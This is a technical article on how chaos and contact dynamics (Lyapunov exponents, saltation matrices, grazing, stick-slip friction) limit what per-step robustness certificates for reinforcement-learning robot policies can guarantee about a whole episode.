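# Chaotic and contact-rich dynamics: why small action differences can change a whole episode

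## Policies, episodes and per-step action certificates

In chaotic dynamics, two nearly identical states move apart exponentially while both stay within a bounded region. In contact-rich dynamics, bodies repeatedly touch, separate, stick and slide, as a walking robot's feet do on a floor. Both matter for a machine that chooses each action from its latest measurements, because each action changes what the machine measures next and so can change every later action. A tiny difference in one motor command can therefore determine whether a robot keeps walking or falls.

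The controller of such a robot is often a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. The policy is the rule that maps an observation to an action. The policy and the environment form a closed loop, and one run of the loop is an episode. The outcome is whatever someone judges at the end, such as a fall, a dropped object, or the return, which is the sum of the rewards collected during the episode.

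Since about 2020, several groups have found ways to prove that a policy's action changes little, or not at all, when the observation is slightly wrong. Each proof covers a single action, but the people who run the robot care about the outcome of the whole episode. How much does a bound on each action limit that outcome?

### The loop and the observation error

Let s(t) be the state of a walking robot at control step t, π its policy, and f the physics that carries the robot through one step. With an error δ(t) in the observation, the loop is

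s(t+1) = f(s(t), π(s(t) + δ(t))).

The error appears only in the input to π. The robot chooses its action using a slightly wrong estimate of its posture, while the effects of gravity and contact with the floor depend on its true posture. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* with a car that plans its route from a faulty GPS reading and drives into a wall. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) still follow this convention in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, perturbing the observed state and leaving the true one unchanged.

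One example is HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot that runs in a vertical plane in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Its state has 17 numbers: height, pitch, six joint angles, the rates at which these eight change, and forward speed. Every 0.05 seconds, the policy returns six motor commands between −1 and 1. In *BernBRS*, Albool and Shoukry (2026) use 5 millimetres in height, 0.01 radians (about half a degree) in pitch and 0.002 radians in each joint angle as representative sensor errors, though they chose these values and did not measure them.

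Modest errors can ruin an episode if they come in the wrong pattern. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary policy on Walker2d, another simulated two-legged robot, and it earned an average return of about 4,620. Random errors of up to 0.05 in each normalised coordinate lowered the return only slightly, to 4,480. When an attacker chose the errors at every step, within the same limit, the return fell to about 914. Testing with random noise is therefore a poor guide to the worst case, which is why people want proofs that cover every error up to a stated size.

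### Certificates for discrete actions

Suppose first that the robot has three possible actions: step left, step right or stand. A per-step certificate is then a radius r around the current state s, with a proof that π(s + δ) = π(s) for every error δ no larger than r. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines the certificate this way and computes it by smoothing. It adds random Gaussian noise to the observation many times, averages the network's estimate of each action's value, and takes the action with the highest average. Averaging over noise makes these estimates change slowly as the observation changes, so a small error cannot erase a clear lead for the best action.

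Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, use votes in place of averages. Each noisy copy of the observation votes for one action. If p₁ is the winner's share of the votes and p₂ the runner-up's, then

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and shares of 90 and 10 per cent, r is about 0.128.

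The averaging method has a weakness that motivated the switch to votes. Averages have to be scaled to lie between 0 and 1, which requires knowing the full range of values the network can produce. Wu and colleagues estimate this range from a sample of states, and if the estimate is too narrow, the claimed radius will be too large. In a worked example by Sun and colleagues, the same two averages give a radius of 0.007 if the range runs from −10 to 10, and 0.086 if it runs from −3.5 to 3.5.

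Sun and colleagues estimate the vote from 100 noisy copies and correct for sampling error at a 5 per cent level, which reduces the radius of 0.128 above to about 0.076. At that noise level, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of at most about 0.116. Their best agents came close to this maximum, with 0.104 on the Atari game Pong and 0.113 on Freeway. The 5 per cent level applies to each state separately. An Atari episode in their set-up lasts 2,500 steps, so a joint guarantee for all of them would need a far stricter level at each step, and therefore more samples or smaller radii.

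Training can enlarge the radii. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) trains the policy with a loss tied to the single-step radius, because a radius for the whole episode can be derived from the radii at single steps.

### Certificates for continuous actions

Motor torques are continuous, so any change in the observation may shift them slightly. As Sun and colleagues point out, no radius around the observation then guarantees an unchanged action. One can instead prove that the action changes by at most some amount η, called the action deviation.

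The simplest way to get η is to pass a whole interval of observations through the network. In each layer, the centre of the interval goes through the weights like an ordinary input, and the radius is multiplied by their absolute values. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) gives this rule. If a neuron has weights 2 and −3 and each of its inputs is uncertain by 0.01, its output is uncertain by 0.05. This method takes little computation but ignores how the neurons' values vary together, so the result can be much too wide. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) lists alternatives, some of which give tighter bounds but take more computation.

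A second method limits the steepness of the whole network. A policy has Lipschitz bound γ if two observations a distance d apart never produce actions more than γd apart, which gives η = γ‖δ‖. Multiplying the layers' largest stretching factors gives a valid but usually loose γ. Computing the smallest valid γ is intractable for large networks. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, built the limit into the network and trained it to swing up a pendulum. The policy with γ = 4 did almost as well as an unconstrained one in calm conditions (−157 against −153, where 0 would be perfect). Under adversarial observation errors of size 0.11, it kept the pendulum up with minor oscillations, while the unconstrained policy could not. The proven bound in that test was 4 × 0.11 = 0.44, on a torque that runs from −1 to 1, so the pendulum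 did better than η alone would suggest.

Smoothing also works here if, as Sun and colleagues do, one takes the median action over noisy copies of the observation. With σ = 0.2, an observation error of size 0.1 can move that median no further than the 31st or 69th percentile of the actions sampled without the error. The distance between those percentiles depends on the policy. On their Walker task, the error of 0.1 allowed an average deviation of about 0.14 for one of their retrained policies and about 0.50 for an ordinary policy smoothed only at test time.

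Albool and Shoukry penalised the width of the action intervals directly during training to keep them small. For observation errors of up to 0.05 in standardised units, their HalfCheetah controller reached an action half-width of 0.0455, a little over 2 per cent of the full range of a motor command in either direction. The robot still fell in some episodes. In one, it tipped forward over its head, landed on its back and lay there for the remaining 530 steps. This doesn't contradict the certificate, which limits how far each command can be from the one the policy would have given with perfect sensors. The policy would sometimes fall even with perfect sensors.

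### Identical runs and nearly identical runs

The two kinds of certificate behave quite differently in a closed loop, even though they look like a strong and a weak version of the same thing.

Two runs start from the same s(0) in an environment with discrete actions and no randomness, one with perfect observations and one with observation errors. If the error at step 0 lies within the certified radius, both runs take the same action, so f carries both to the same s(1). The same argument applies at each later state, so if the certificate covers the actual error at every visited state, the two runs have identical trajectories and outcomes. Wu and colleagues conclude that the return does not change when the error stays below the smallest radius along the run. This holds however chaotic the robot's dynamics are, because there is no deviation to grow. Since the run with errors visits only the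 states of the error-free run, it is enough to compute radii along a single error-free run.

With continuous actions, the certificate allows the torque to differ by up to η at the first step, so the disturbed run may reach a slightly different s(1). From then on, its observation differs from the clean one because of both sensor error and a real difference in posture, and a certificate computed at the clean state for sensor error alone may not cover the sum. A Lipschitz bound holds everywhere, but the action deviation it allows grows with the distance between the runs, up to γ times the sum of the posture difference and the sensor error. Following the loop rigorously requires bounding the actions over a whole set of states, propagating that set through the physics, and repeating from the result, as *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*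 (2026) does.

The discrete guarantee is exact, but one uncertified step can undo it for the rest of the episode. If 999 of an episode's 1,000 steps are certified, the robot may still step left instead of right at the remaining one, and the radii along the old trajectory don't apply to the new one. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, argue that one such failure in the middle of a step-by-step proof makes the claim about total reward vacuous or impractical to compute. They also explain why a failed proof need not mean a lost game. In Pong, the paddle's action matters much more as the ball arrives than while the ball is flying away.

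One of Zhang and colleagues' Pong agents kept the perfect score of 21 under attack, although none of its actions had a certificate. A certificate may be missing because the proof method is too loose, or because the choice of action hardly matters at that step.

### Why two apparently equal runs end differently

When one run ends in a walk and another in a fall, chaos is one of at least four possible explanations, and they require different remedies.

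- The loop may enlarge a small difference by a roughly constant factor per step, at a rate that the maximal Lyapunov exponent measures. A difference that doubles every ten steps grows about a thousandfold in 100 steps, or five seconds of HalfCheetah's time.
- A contact may switch. In one run the foot clears the edge of a stair by a millimetre, and in the other it catches. The trajectories part within a step or two, with no long build-up, and this can happen to a robot whose gait is otherwise stable.
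- The runs may never have been equal. Nobody can set a real robot down twice in exactly the same posture, and a few millimetres may escape the sensors. A certificate against observation error does not remove this difference. Even if the policy picks identical actions in both runs, f starts from two different true states.
- Chance may enter through the policy or the environment. Many trained policies draw each action from a probability distribution, and a smoothed policy that votes with 100 random copies can pick differently on the same observation when the vote is close. An environment may add random pushes or vary the friction.

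These four causes often act together. For example, an unmeasured difference at the start can grow through the loop until the robot misses a foothold and falls. The spread of outcomes alone does not show which causes were involved. Zhang and colleagues report that an ordinary policy on a simulated humanoid had an average return of 5,271 over 50 undisturbed episodes, with a standard deviation of 1,074, and any of the four could have contributed to that spread. In a simulator, researchers can copy the full state, fix the random numbers, change a single action by a known amount and compare the results. This rules out chance and unequal starts, leaving growth and contact to explain how the episodes diverge.

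For a policy with continuous actions, the certificate gives only η. Suppose every motor command of a HalfCheetah stays within 0.0455 of what it would have been, for 1,000 steps. Whether a robot that would have kept running still does so depends on how fast the loop enlarges or shrinks a deviation, and on the outcome margin, which is the smallest change of state that would change the outcome.

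## How Lyapunov exponents measure the growth of small deviations

The maximal Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the rate at which a closed loop enlarges or shrinks a very small difference between two runs. To measure it, one starts a run from s(0) and another from a state a tiny distance away, with the same policy in both and no randomness. If Δ(t) is the difference between the two states after t control steps, then as long as it stays small

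|Δ(t)| ≈ |Δ(0)| · e^(λt).

With λ = 0.16 per step, the difference grows by 17 per cent a step and doubles every 4.3 steps. With λ = −0.16, it shrinks by 15 per cent a step.

Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, define λ through two limits:

λ = lim(t→∞) lim(|Δ(0)|→0) (1/t) · ln(|Δ(t)| / |Δ(0)|),

where Δ(0) points in whichever direction gives the largest value. The order of the limits matters. A robot's joints can only turn so far, so two postures can never differ by more than some maximum. If one kept Δ(0) at a fixed size and let t grow, the logarithm would stop growing, and dividing it by t would give zero for even the most chaotic robot. Shrinking Δ(0) first removes this ceiling.

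A robot whose state has n numbers has n Lyapunov exponents, together called its spectrum. *Predictability*, by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, explains the spectrum with a tiny ball of starting states. The loop stretches and squeezes the ball into an ellipsoid, and each axis grows or shrinks at the rate given by its own exponent. Nearly every small deviation has some part along the fastest-growing axis, and that part soon outgrows the rest, so people often call the largest exponent "the" Lyapunov exponent.

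### How the policy changes the exponent

One step of the closed loop is F(s) = f(s, π(s)). By the chain rule, that step multiplies a small deviation by the matrix

M(t) = ∂f/∂s + ∂f/∂a · ∂π/∂s,

the Jacobian of the loop at s(t). Here ∂f/∂s is the effect of a difference in posture when the motor commands stay the same, ∂f/∂a is the effect of a difference in the commands, and ∂π/∂s is the policy's slope, or how strongly its commands react to a difference in posture. Over t steps the matrices multiply:

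Δ(t) ≈ M(t−1) · … · M(1) · M(0) · Δ(0).

*The Lyapunov Characteristic Exponents and their computation* (Skokos, 2008) builds the theory on such products. The exponent is their average logarithmic growth per step. Under fairly general conditions, Oseledec's theorem guarantees that this average converges for almost every starting state.

An example from Wang, Herbert and Gao can be worked by hand. The state is a single number, the physics is s(t+1) = (1 − s(t)) · a(t), and the policy is a = θs, so θ is the policy's slope. The formula above gives M = −θs + (1 − s)θ = θ(1 − 2s). With θ = 2.5, the loop settles at s = 0.6, where M = −0.5, so each step halves a deviation and λ = ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. With the same physics but θ = 4, the state wanders over the whole interval from 0 to 1, a deviation doubles per step on average, and λ = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

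A flatter policy doesn't always keep deviations smaller, though. If s(t+1) = 1.1 · s(t) + a(t), deviations grow by 10 per cent a step when a(t) is always zero, but halve at each step under a policy with slope −0.6. A Lipschitz bound on the policy therefore limits both how much the policy can add to a deviation and how strongly it can correct one.

Trained neural networks show the same dependence. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Young and Pugeault, 2024) estimated the exponents of simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of control tasks. When the robots received no actions, λ was zero in every task. When a policy had to balance a pole on a cart, λ was negative for two training algorithms (SAC and TD3) and about 0.025 for a third, Dreamer V3. The Dreamer V3 policy still earned 979 of a possible 1,000 points. The cart and pole did not come to rest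 under its control, but kept moving irregularly inside a small region where the reward is high.

### Stable, chaotic and unstable loops

The sum of all the exponents is the rate at which the volume of the small ball changes. Young and Pugeault classify a loop by the signs of the largest exponent and of the sum:

| Largest exponent | Sum of exponents | Loop | Nearby runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| negative | negative | stable | converge |
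| positive | negative | chaotic | separate, but stay in a bounded region |
| positive | positive | unstable | separate, and the volume they fill grows |

Runs can separate even while the volume shrinks. Suppose a state has two numbers, with exponents 0.16 and −0.30. After ten steps, a small disc of states is about five times as long and a twentieth as wide, so its area has fallen to about a quarter. If the motion stays within a bounded region, the loop has to fold this lengthening strip back on itself repeatedly. The strip ends up on a chaotic attractor, where an attractor is any set of states towards which trajectories settle.

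The table is a rule of thumb, and it misclassifies some simple systems. The one-number example with θ = 4 has a single exponent, ln 2, so the sum is positive, but s never leaves the interval from 0 to 1 because the map sends pairs of different states to the same next state. The rule assumes this doesn't happen. A pole balanced exactly upright on a hinge with friction has a positive largest exponent and a negative sum, but it isn't chaotic because it tips over and comes to rest. Wang, Herbert and Gao note that unstable equilibria can have positive exponents without chaos. Evidence of chaos should therefore come from states that the loop keeps visiting, not from a balance point it leaves for good.

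### Estimating the exponents

The standard method is due to Giancarlo Benettin and co-workers. With a simulator it goes as follows.

1. Choose a starting state and make one slightly perturbed copy of it for each number in the state, with the perturbations at right angles to each other.
2. Simulate the original and all the copies for a few steps.
3. Measure how much the first perturbation has grown. Subtract from the second the part that points along the first, and measure the remainder. Subtract from the third the parts along the first two, and so on (Gram–Schmidt orthonormalisation).
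4. Shrink or stretch every perturbation back to its original length, keep the new directions, and go back to step 2.
5. For each perturbation, average the logarithms of the growth factors and divide by the number of steps per round.

If the first perturbation grows from 0.0001 to 0.0005 in a round of ten steps, that round contributes a growth rate of ln 5 / 10 ≈ 0.16 per step. Without the rescaling, the perturbation would soon be too large for the linear approximation. The subtraction stops the perturbations from all turning towards the fastest-growing direction, which would make the angles between them too small to compute with, as Skokos explains.

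Young and Pugeault ran each policy from 20 starting states for 1,000 steps, in rounds of ten steps, with perturbations of 0.0001. They chose a perturbation that was tiny but large enough to avoid numerical precision errors. Another method multiplies the Jacobians directly instead of using perturbed copies. Skokos reports that researchers first compared pairs of nearby runs but mostly gave this up because following the deviation through its own equations was more reliable and efficient.

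Every such estimate comes from a finite run, and its error shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, so small positive values are hard to interpret. If a deviation grows in proportion to time, as when one robot walks slightly faster than another, the true exponent is zero, but the estimate after 1,000 steps is about ln(1,000)/1,000 ≈ 0.007. *GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026) reports a value of 0.003 for a simulated humanoid after retraining. Because this is below 0.007, it is hard to distinguish from zero unless the run is much longer. An exponent of 0.16 is far enough above 0.007 to avoid this problem.

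### The prediction horizon and its limits

If the deviation starts at size δ and one can tolerate a deviation of size Δ, setting δ · e^(λT) = Δ gives the prediction horizon

T = ln(Δ/δ) / λ.

For Dreamer V3 on a simulated walker, λ was about 0.16, so a deviation of 0.0001 reaches size 1 after ln(10,000)/0.16 ≈ 58 steps. Better sensors can reduce the starting deviation, but this extends the prediction horizon surprisingly little. Making the deviation ten times smaller adds only 14 steps, and making it a million times smaller extends the horizon to 144 steps. Halving λ doubles the original horizon to 115 steps, so changing the policy is usually a better way to get longer predictions than improving the sensors.

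Deviations grow quickly along some stretches of a trajectory and hardly at all along others, so the horizon depends on where a run starts. The formula ignores this variation because it assumes a uniform growth rate. Boffetta and colleagues illustrate the variation with the Lorenz equations, a three-variable model of convection. At one parameter setting, λ is 0.90 per unit of time, and the horizon averages 10.8 with a standard deviation of about 1.8. At another, λ is 1.18, and the horizon averages 8.2 with a standard deviation of 4.4. Although the two exponents are fairly close, the average horizon in the second case is a poor guide to any particular run.

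The exponent also describes only infinitesimal deviations, and real ones stop growing exponentially once they are large. Boffetta and colleagues construct a case in which this makes λ almost irrelevant. Two of the state's numbers give the position of a point that rotates regularly. A third follows the chaotic map above with θ = 4 and pushes the point with strength 0.00001. The whole system has λ ≈ ln 2, so an initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ in the chaotic number makes that number unpredictable after about 33 steps. Its error then stops growing and acts on the point like weak random noise. The error in the point's position grows only with the square root of time, and takes on the order of 10¹⁰ steps to become large. A humanoid whose arms swing chaotically while its torso stays steady might be a similar case.

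The finite-size exponent, which *Predictability in the large* introduced, measures the growth of deviations of realistic size. It is ln 2 divided by the average time a deviation of size δ takes to double, measured over many repetitions. For very small δ it equals λ, and for larger δ it can be much lower. *Predictability in Systems with Many Characteristic Times* finds that a turbulent flow can stay predictable for much longer than 1/λ when deviations are finite. λ can also underestimate the effect of a finite deviation. A gait with a negative λ corrects infinitesimal deviations, but a push that makes the robot miss a foothold may still bring it down.

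Finally, λ takes into account every direction of the state, including those that don't matter for the task. The walker's state in Young and Pugeault's experiments includes the horizontal position of its torso. If neither the physics nor the policy depends on that position, a robot that starts a centimetre ahead stays a centimetre ahead, and this deviation has an exponent of exactly zero. λ then can't be negative, however well the walker recovers from disturbances. A positive λ doesn't necessarily mean poor performance either, since the chaotic cart and pole earned nearly the maximum score.

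### Maps of finite-time exponents

Growth varies from state to state, and Nasir and Zenati (2025) map this variation for learned policies in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*. They simulate the policy for a fixed number of steps T from every point of a grid and compare where neighbouring points end up. If R is the largest ratio of final to initial distance between neighbours of a state s, the finite-time exponent at s is ln(R)/T. When the exponent is plotted over the grid, high values tend to form ridges. A ridge separates starting states with different futures, such as those from which the agent passes an obstacle on the left and those from which it passes on the right.

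Nasir and Zenati interpret a ridge around an obstacle as a safety barrier the agent has learned, and score policies by the average exponent in the cells next to obstacles. In a grid world with one wall, training raised the score from 0.004 to 0.099. But in a world with scattered blocks, the untrained agent scored 0.085 and the fully trained one 0.081. The score evidently doesn't separate good policies from bad ones, because a high exponent means only that neighbouring starts lead to different places.

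The maps also limit how far apart two trajectories can end up. Within a convex region where the exponent never exceeds σ, two states that start a distance d apart are at most d · e^(σT) apart after T steps. For a policy that balances a pendulum, σ was about 0.72 over 20 steps, so guaranteeing a final separation below 0.05 requires starting states within 3 × 10⁻⁸ of each other. This is far stricter than the pendulum needs, since in simulation the policy brought it upright from every start on the grid. The bound is so strict because it applies the worst growth found anywhere in the region to every pair of states. It isn't quite a proof, because σ comes from a finite grid, and a narrow ridge of higher exponents could lie between the grid points.

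Their most useful finding concerned a publicly available policy for LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down on a pad. Many trajectories got stuck away from the pad. A plot of where trajectories end exposed this flaw, while the exponent map was noisy. Counting successful landings would probably have exposed it too. The lander's state has eight numbers, but they mapped only its position, with speed and tilt set to zero. A full grid with 100 points per dimension would need 10¹⁶ simulations, so for walking robots such maps can show only thin slices of the state space.

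### Chaos and the discounted return

Whether large differences between trajectories also change the return depends partly on how much weight the return gives to later rewards. In a discounted return, a reward t steps ahead has weight γ^t, where γ is now the discount factor. The weights shrink exponentially at rate −ln γ per step, and the deviation grows at rate λ.

Wang, Herbert and Gao work out what follows. If λ is below −ln γ, the weights fall faster than the deviation grows, and the return changes at most in proportion to the starting deviation δ. If λ is above −ln γ, the weighted difference keeps growing until the runs have fully separated, after about ln(1/δ)/λ steps. From then on, the two runs' rewards can differ by as much as their range allows, but the remaining weights sum to only γ^(ln(1/δ)/λ) / (1 − γ). Since γ^(ln(1/δ)/λ) is the same number as δ^(−ln γ/λ), the return changes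 by at most

C · δ^α, with α = −ln γ / λ,

for some constant C. A function with this property is Hölder continuous with exponent α. An exponent of 1 is the ordinary Lipschitz case, and the closer α is to 0, the more abruptly the function may change.

For γ = 0.99, −ln γ is about 0.01, so λ = 0.16 is far above the threshold and α is about 0.06. Making the starting deviation 10,000 times smaller lowers the bound by only 44 per cent. Halving the bound requires a starting deviation about 60,000 times smaller.

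This is an upper limit on how much the return can change, and a particular robot's return may change less. As Wang, Herbert and Gao point out, the return is constant if every state earns the same reward, however chaotic the motion is. They also give an example that attains the exponent, which proves that it can't be improved in general. In the example, the state is a single number that the policy multiplies by θ > 1 at each step until it reaches a bound and stays there. A real task attains the limit if the two runs keep earning different rewards. Young and Pugeault cite the theorem as showing that the objective is fractal whenever λ exceeds −ln γ, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

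The theorem also concerns episodes that never end. In a 1,000-step episode with smooth physics, the return is always Lipschitz, but with λ = 0.16 and γ = 0.99 this argument gives a Lipschitz constant above 10⁶⁵, which is too large to be useful in practice. Both versions assume that the physics has no sudden jumps, which hard contact can introduce.

The same exponent limits how fast the return can change as the policy's parameters change, and some experiments support this. Wang, Herbert and Gao changed the parameters by random amounts of different sizes and measured how the spread of the returns depended on the size of the change. For an inverted pendulum, the return was smooth. For the acrobot, a chaotic two-link pendulum, they estimated α at 0.43 with γ = 0.9. For a simulated one-legged hopper, the return was nearly linear along the tested direction with γ = 0.8 but extremely jagged with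 γ = 0.99. These policies had random weights, so the experiments don't show how rough the return is around a trained policy.

Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, use the estimate to explain why the separate network that predicts returns will be out of date if a small policy update can change the return a lot. Giving that network more updates per round made the simplest policy-gradient method perform about as well as PPO, a widely used successor, on standard control tasks. This result is consistent with their explanation, but also with other reasons the predictions might be out of date.

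### Why averages can stay predictable

Many chaotic systems have steady long-run statistics even though their single trajectories are unpredictable. In the one-number example with θ = 4, s is unpredictable after a few dozen steps, but from almost every start it spends about 20 per cent of its time below 0.1, and its long-run average is 0.5. The distribution of visited states is called invariant because a state drawn from it still has the same distribution after one step. Similarly, a walking robot's average speed over an hour could be easy to predict even if the position of its left foot at step 500 is not.

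Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, try to use this regularity in training. Distributional reinforcement learning predicts the whole probability distribution of the return, while ordinary methods predict only its average. Rudd-Jones et al. compare distributions using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Let K be the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two starting states, where the distance after the step is the Wasserstein distance between their next-state distributions. They prove that if γK < 1, the return distributions from two nearby states differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the states.

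The condition is harder to meet than it may look. Rudd-Jones and colleagues acknowledge that in a deterministic, fully observed system K is the growth factor of single trajectories, so chaos violates the condition and the advantage disappears. They expect noise to reduce K in practice, but noise that simply adds a random push to the next state leaves K unchanged. Two nearby states then lead to the same distribution of next states, shifted by exactly as much as the noise-free next states differ, and the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions equals that shift. Noise reduces K only if it makes the average next state depend less on the current one. A steady invariant distribution over thousands of steps doesn't imply that this happens in a single step. Rudd-Jones and colleagues also acknowledge that when the condition does hold, the average return is as smooth as the distribution.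 Any advantage then has to come from easier training.

Their experiments support a modest version of the claim. They compared a distributional method with its ordinary counterpart and PPO on two chaotic maps and two chaotic fluid flows. The distributional method did better than its counterpart in the flows, where the chaos persists, but gained little or nothing on the maps, where a good policy suppresses the chaos. PPO learned about five times as fast as either method and reached the highest return in every system except one of the maps.

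Long-run averages also assume that the run stays on one attractor. If a robot walks chaotically for 900 steps, then falls and stays down, the statistics of its walk don't describe its state after the fall, and they don't predict when the fall will happen.

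## How contact enlarges or removes small deviations

The Jacobians used to compute a Lyapunov exponent describe smooth motion. When a foot hits the floor, however, its velocity changes almost instantly, and two robots in nearly identical states hit the floor at slightly different times. Depending on the kind of contact, the difference between their states may grow enormously or vanish.

### One clean impact

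A ball hits a hard floor at 1 m/s and rebounds at half its impact speed. A second ball, falling at the same speed but 1 mm higher, lands a millisecond later. During that millisecond, gravity speeds up the second ball by about 1 cm/s and slows the first, which is already rising, by the same amount. The second ball then rebounds about 0.5 cm/s faster than the first did. Once both are rising, their velocities differ by about 1.5 cm/s, though they were equal before the first impact.

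The saltation matrix does this calculation for any number of positions and velocities, as long as the deviation is small. Kong, Payne and colleagues (2023), in *Saltation Matrices*, give its general form. For a surface that doesn't move, it is

Ξ = DR + (F⁺ − DR · F⁻) · Dg / (Dg · F⁻),

and a deviation Δ just before the impact becomes ΞΔ just after it. The symbols mean the following.

- g is the distance to the surface, which reaches zero at contact, and Dg is its gradient with respect to the state.
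- R is the reset map, which turns the state just before the impact into the state just after it. For the ball, it keeps the height and multiplies the velocity by −0.5. DR is its Jacobian.
- F⁻ and F⁺ are the rates at which the state changes just before and just after the impact.

The formula follows from the difference in arrival time. The second run arrives late by τ = −(Dg · Δ)/(Dg · F⁻), its extra distance divided by its approach speed. During that time it still moves under F⁻, while the first run already moves under F⁺. Once the second run resets, the difference between them is DR · (Δ + F⁻τ) − F⁺τ, and substituting τ gives ΞΔ.

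For a ball with approach speed v, gravity G and rebound fraction e (the coefficient of restitution), this works out as

height difference after = −e · (height difference before),

velocity difference after = (1 + e)(G/v) · (height difference before) − e · (velocity difference before).

With the numbers above, the velocity difference is 1.5 × 9.8 × 0.001 ≈ 0.015 m/s, as before, whereas the Jacobian of the reset map alone would have given zero.

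A control step in which a foot lands has a Jacobian, which is the product of the Jacobians of the smooth motion before and after the impact, with Ξ between them. A robot whose feet always land cleanly and in the same order therefore has an ordinary Lyapunov exponent. Kong and colleagues show that Ξ is the identity matrix when a foot lifts off, because the contact force has already fallen to zero, so liftoff does not change the product.

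The formula applies only when neighbouring runs go through the same contacts in the same order and the trajectory meets the surface at more than zero speed, because the approach speed is in the denominator.

### Bouncing between two discs

A curved surface also enlarges deviations by changing the direction of the bounce. Suppose a point bounces head-on, without losing speed, between two fixed discs of radius r = 5 cm whose surfaces are L = 20 cm apart. If it stays on the line between the centres, it bounces forever. If it arrives a small distance y off the line, the surface there is tilted by y/r, and the reflection turns the path by twice that, 2y/r. Over the next flight, this turn carries the point sideways by 2Ly/r = 8y.

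Let d be the sideways drift during the flight that has just ended. Each bounce then gives

new d = d + 8y,

new y = y + new d = 9y + d.

The growth factor m per bounce solves m² − 10m + 1 = 0, so m = 5 + √24 ≈ 9.9. (The other solution, about 0.1, applies to a combination of y and d that shrinks.) If the point first arrives 1 micrometre off the line with no drift, its offsets at the next five arrivals are 9, 89, 881, 8,721 and 86,329 micrometres. The last offset is 8.6 cm, more than the disc's radius, so the point misses the disc after five bounces. The linear formula is no longer accurate at that size, but the exact geometry also gives a miss.

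Making the first arrival ten times more precise adds about one bounce, because each bounce multiplies the deviation by 9.9. The exponent is therefore ln 9.9 ≈ 2.3 per bounce. The orbit is unstable but not chaotic, because the point soon leaves the discs and never returns.

If the point instead bounces between two hollow dishes of radius 15 cm, again 20 cm apart, the tilt of the surface turns it back towards the line, and a small offset oscillates without growing. Kong and colleagues describe research on tuning such shape terms to make repetitive robot motions stable without feedback.

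### Grazing

At the boundary between a hit and a near miss, the approach speed is zero and the saltation matrix is undefined. Suppose a moving part swings past a smooth obstacle, curving away from it with acceleration A. If its path would have gone a depth h into the obstacle, it hits the surface with an approach speed of √(2Ah). With A = 10 m/s², reducing the depth from 100 micrometres to 1 micrometre reduces the approach speed only from 45 mm/s to 4.5 mm/s. The approach speed is Hölder continuous in h with exponent ½, and its slope at h = 0 is infinite.

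Engineers usually study this with a mass on a spring that a periodic force shakes against a stop. They record the state once per cycle and study the map from each record to the next. *Singularity in the discrete-time model of impacting mechanical systems* (2015) explains that this map is linear when the mass misses the stop but has a square-root term when it hits. The map's stretching of small deviations becomes infinite as the hit approaches a graze. The paper also proves that the determinant of the Jacobian doesn't change across the graze, so the map shrinks deviations in another direction by an equally extreme factor.

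A repeating motion that begins at a graze includes an impact of almost zero speed. Such a motion is unstable except at special shaking frequencies, according to *Grazing bifurcations of linear impact oscillators in the zero damping limit* (2026). In *Resonant grazing bifurcations revisited*, Simpson and Ghosh (2026) analyse the exceptions, in which the shaking frequency is a particular multiple of the natural frequency, so that the square-root term cancels after one or more cycles. They use this to explain a laboratory experiment in which an oscillator settled into a stable rhythm, with one impact every two cycles, very soon after it began to touch the stop. Infinite sensitivity at a single contact therefore doesn't always make the long-run motion irregular.

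### Sticking and sliding

Contact can also change without a collision. Under Coulomb's law, an object doesn't slide until the sideways force exceeds the static friction coefficient times the force pressing the surfaces together. Once it slides, friction equals the kinetic coefficient times the pressing force. If the two coefficients are equal, friction doesn't change abruptly when sliding begins, and Kong and colleagues show that the transition leaves a small deviation unchanged. If the kinetic coefficient is lower, friction drops suddenly, and a difference in when sliding begins becomes a difference in velocity.

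For example, a gripper pulls a 1 kg block along a table with a slowly rising force, and the coefficients of static and kinetic friction are 0.5 and 0.4. The block breaks loose at about 4.9 N, and its acceleration jumps from zero to about 1 m/s². If the pull rises at 5 N per second, a second run with a pull 0.05 N weaker starts the block 10 milliseconds later, when the block in the first run is already moving 1 cm/s faster. If the pull rises at 0.5 N per second, the same difference in force delays the block by 100 milliseconds and leaves it 10 cm/s behind.

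If the pull levels off near the static friction limit, a small difference in force determines whether the block moves. The block stays still if the pull peaks at 4.89 N but accelerates at about 1 m/s² if it peaks at 4.92 N. If the static and kinetic friction coefficients were equal, a pull just above the limit would barely accelerate it. The size of this effect depends on the gap between the coefficients, which is hard to measure, and Kong and colleagues warn that the saltation matrix for this case is very prone to modelling errors.

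When two blocks slide to rest, the difference between their velocities disappears, but they may stop in different places.

### Impacts at the same moment

A phone 7 cm wide and 14 cm tall that lands upright on its lower edge at 2 m/s stands still if both corners touch and stop at the same instant. If the left corner lands slightly earlier, and neither corner slips or rebounds, the phone turns clockwise about that corner until the right corner lands, then pivots over the right corner at about 6 radians per second. About 4.5 radians per second is enough to topple a uniform rectangle of this size, so the phone falls to the right. If the right corner lands first, it falls to the left.

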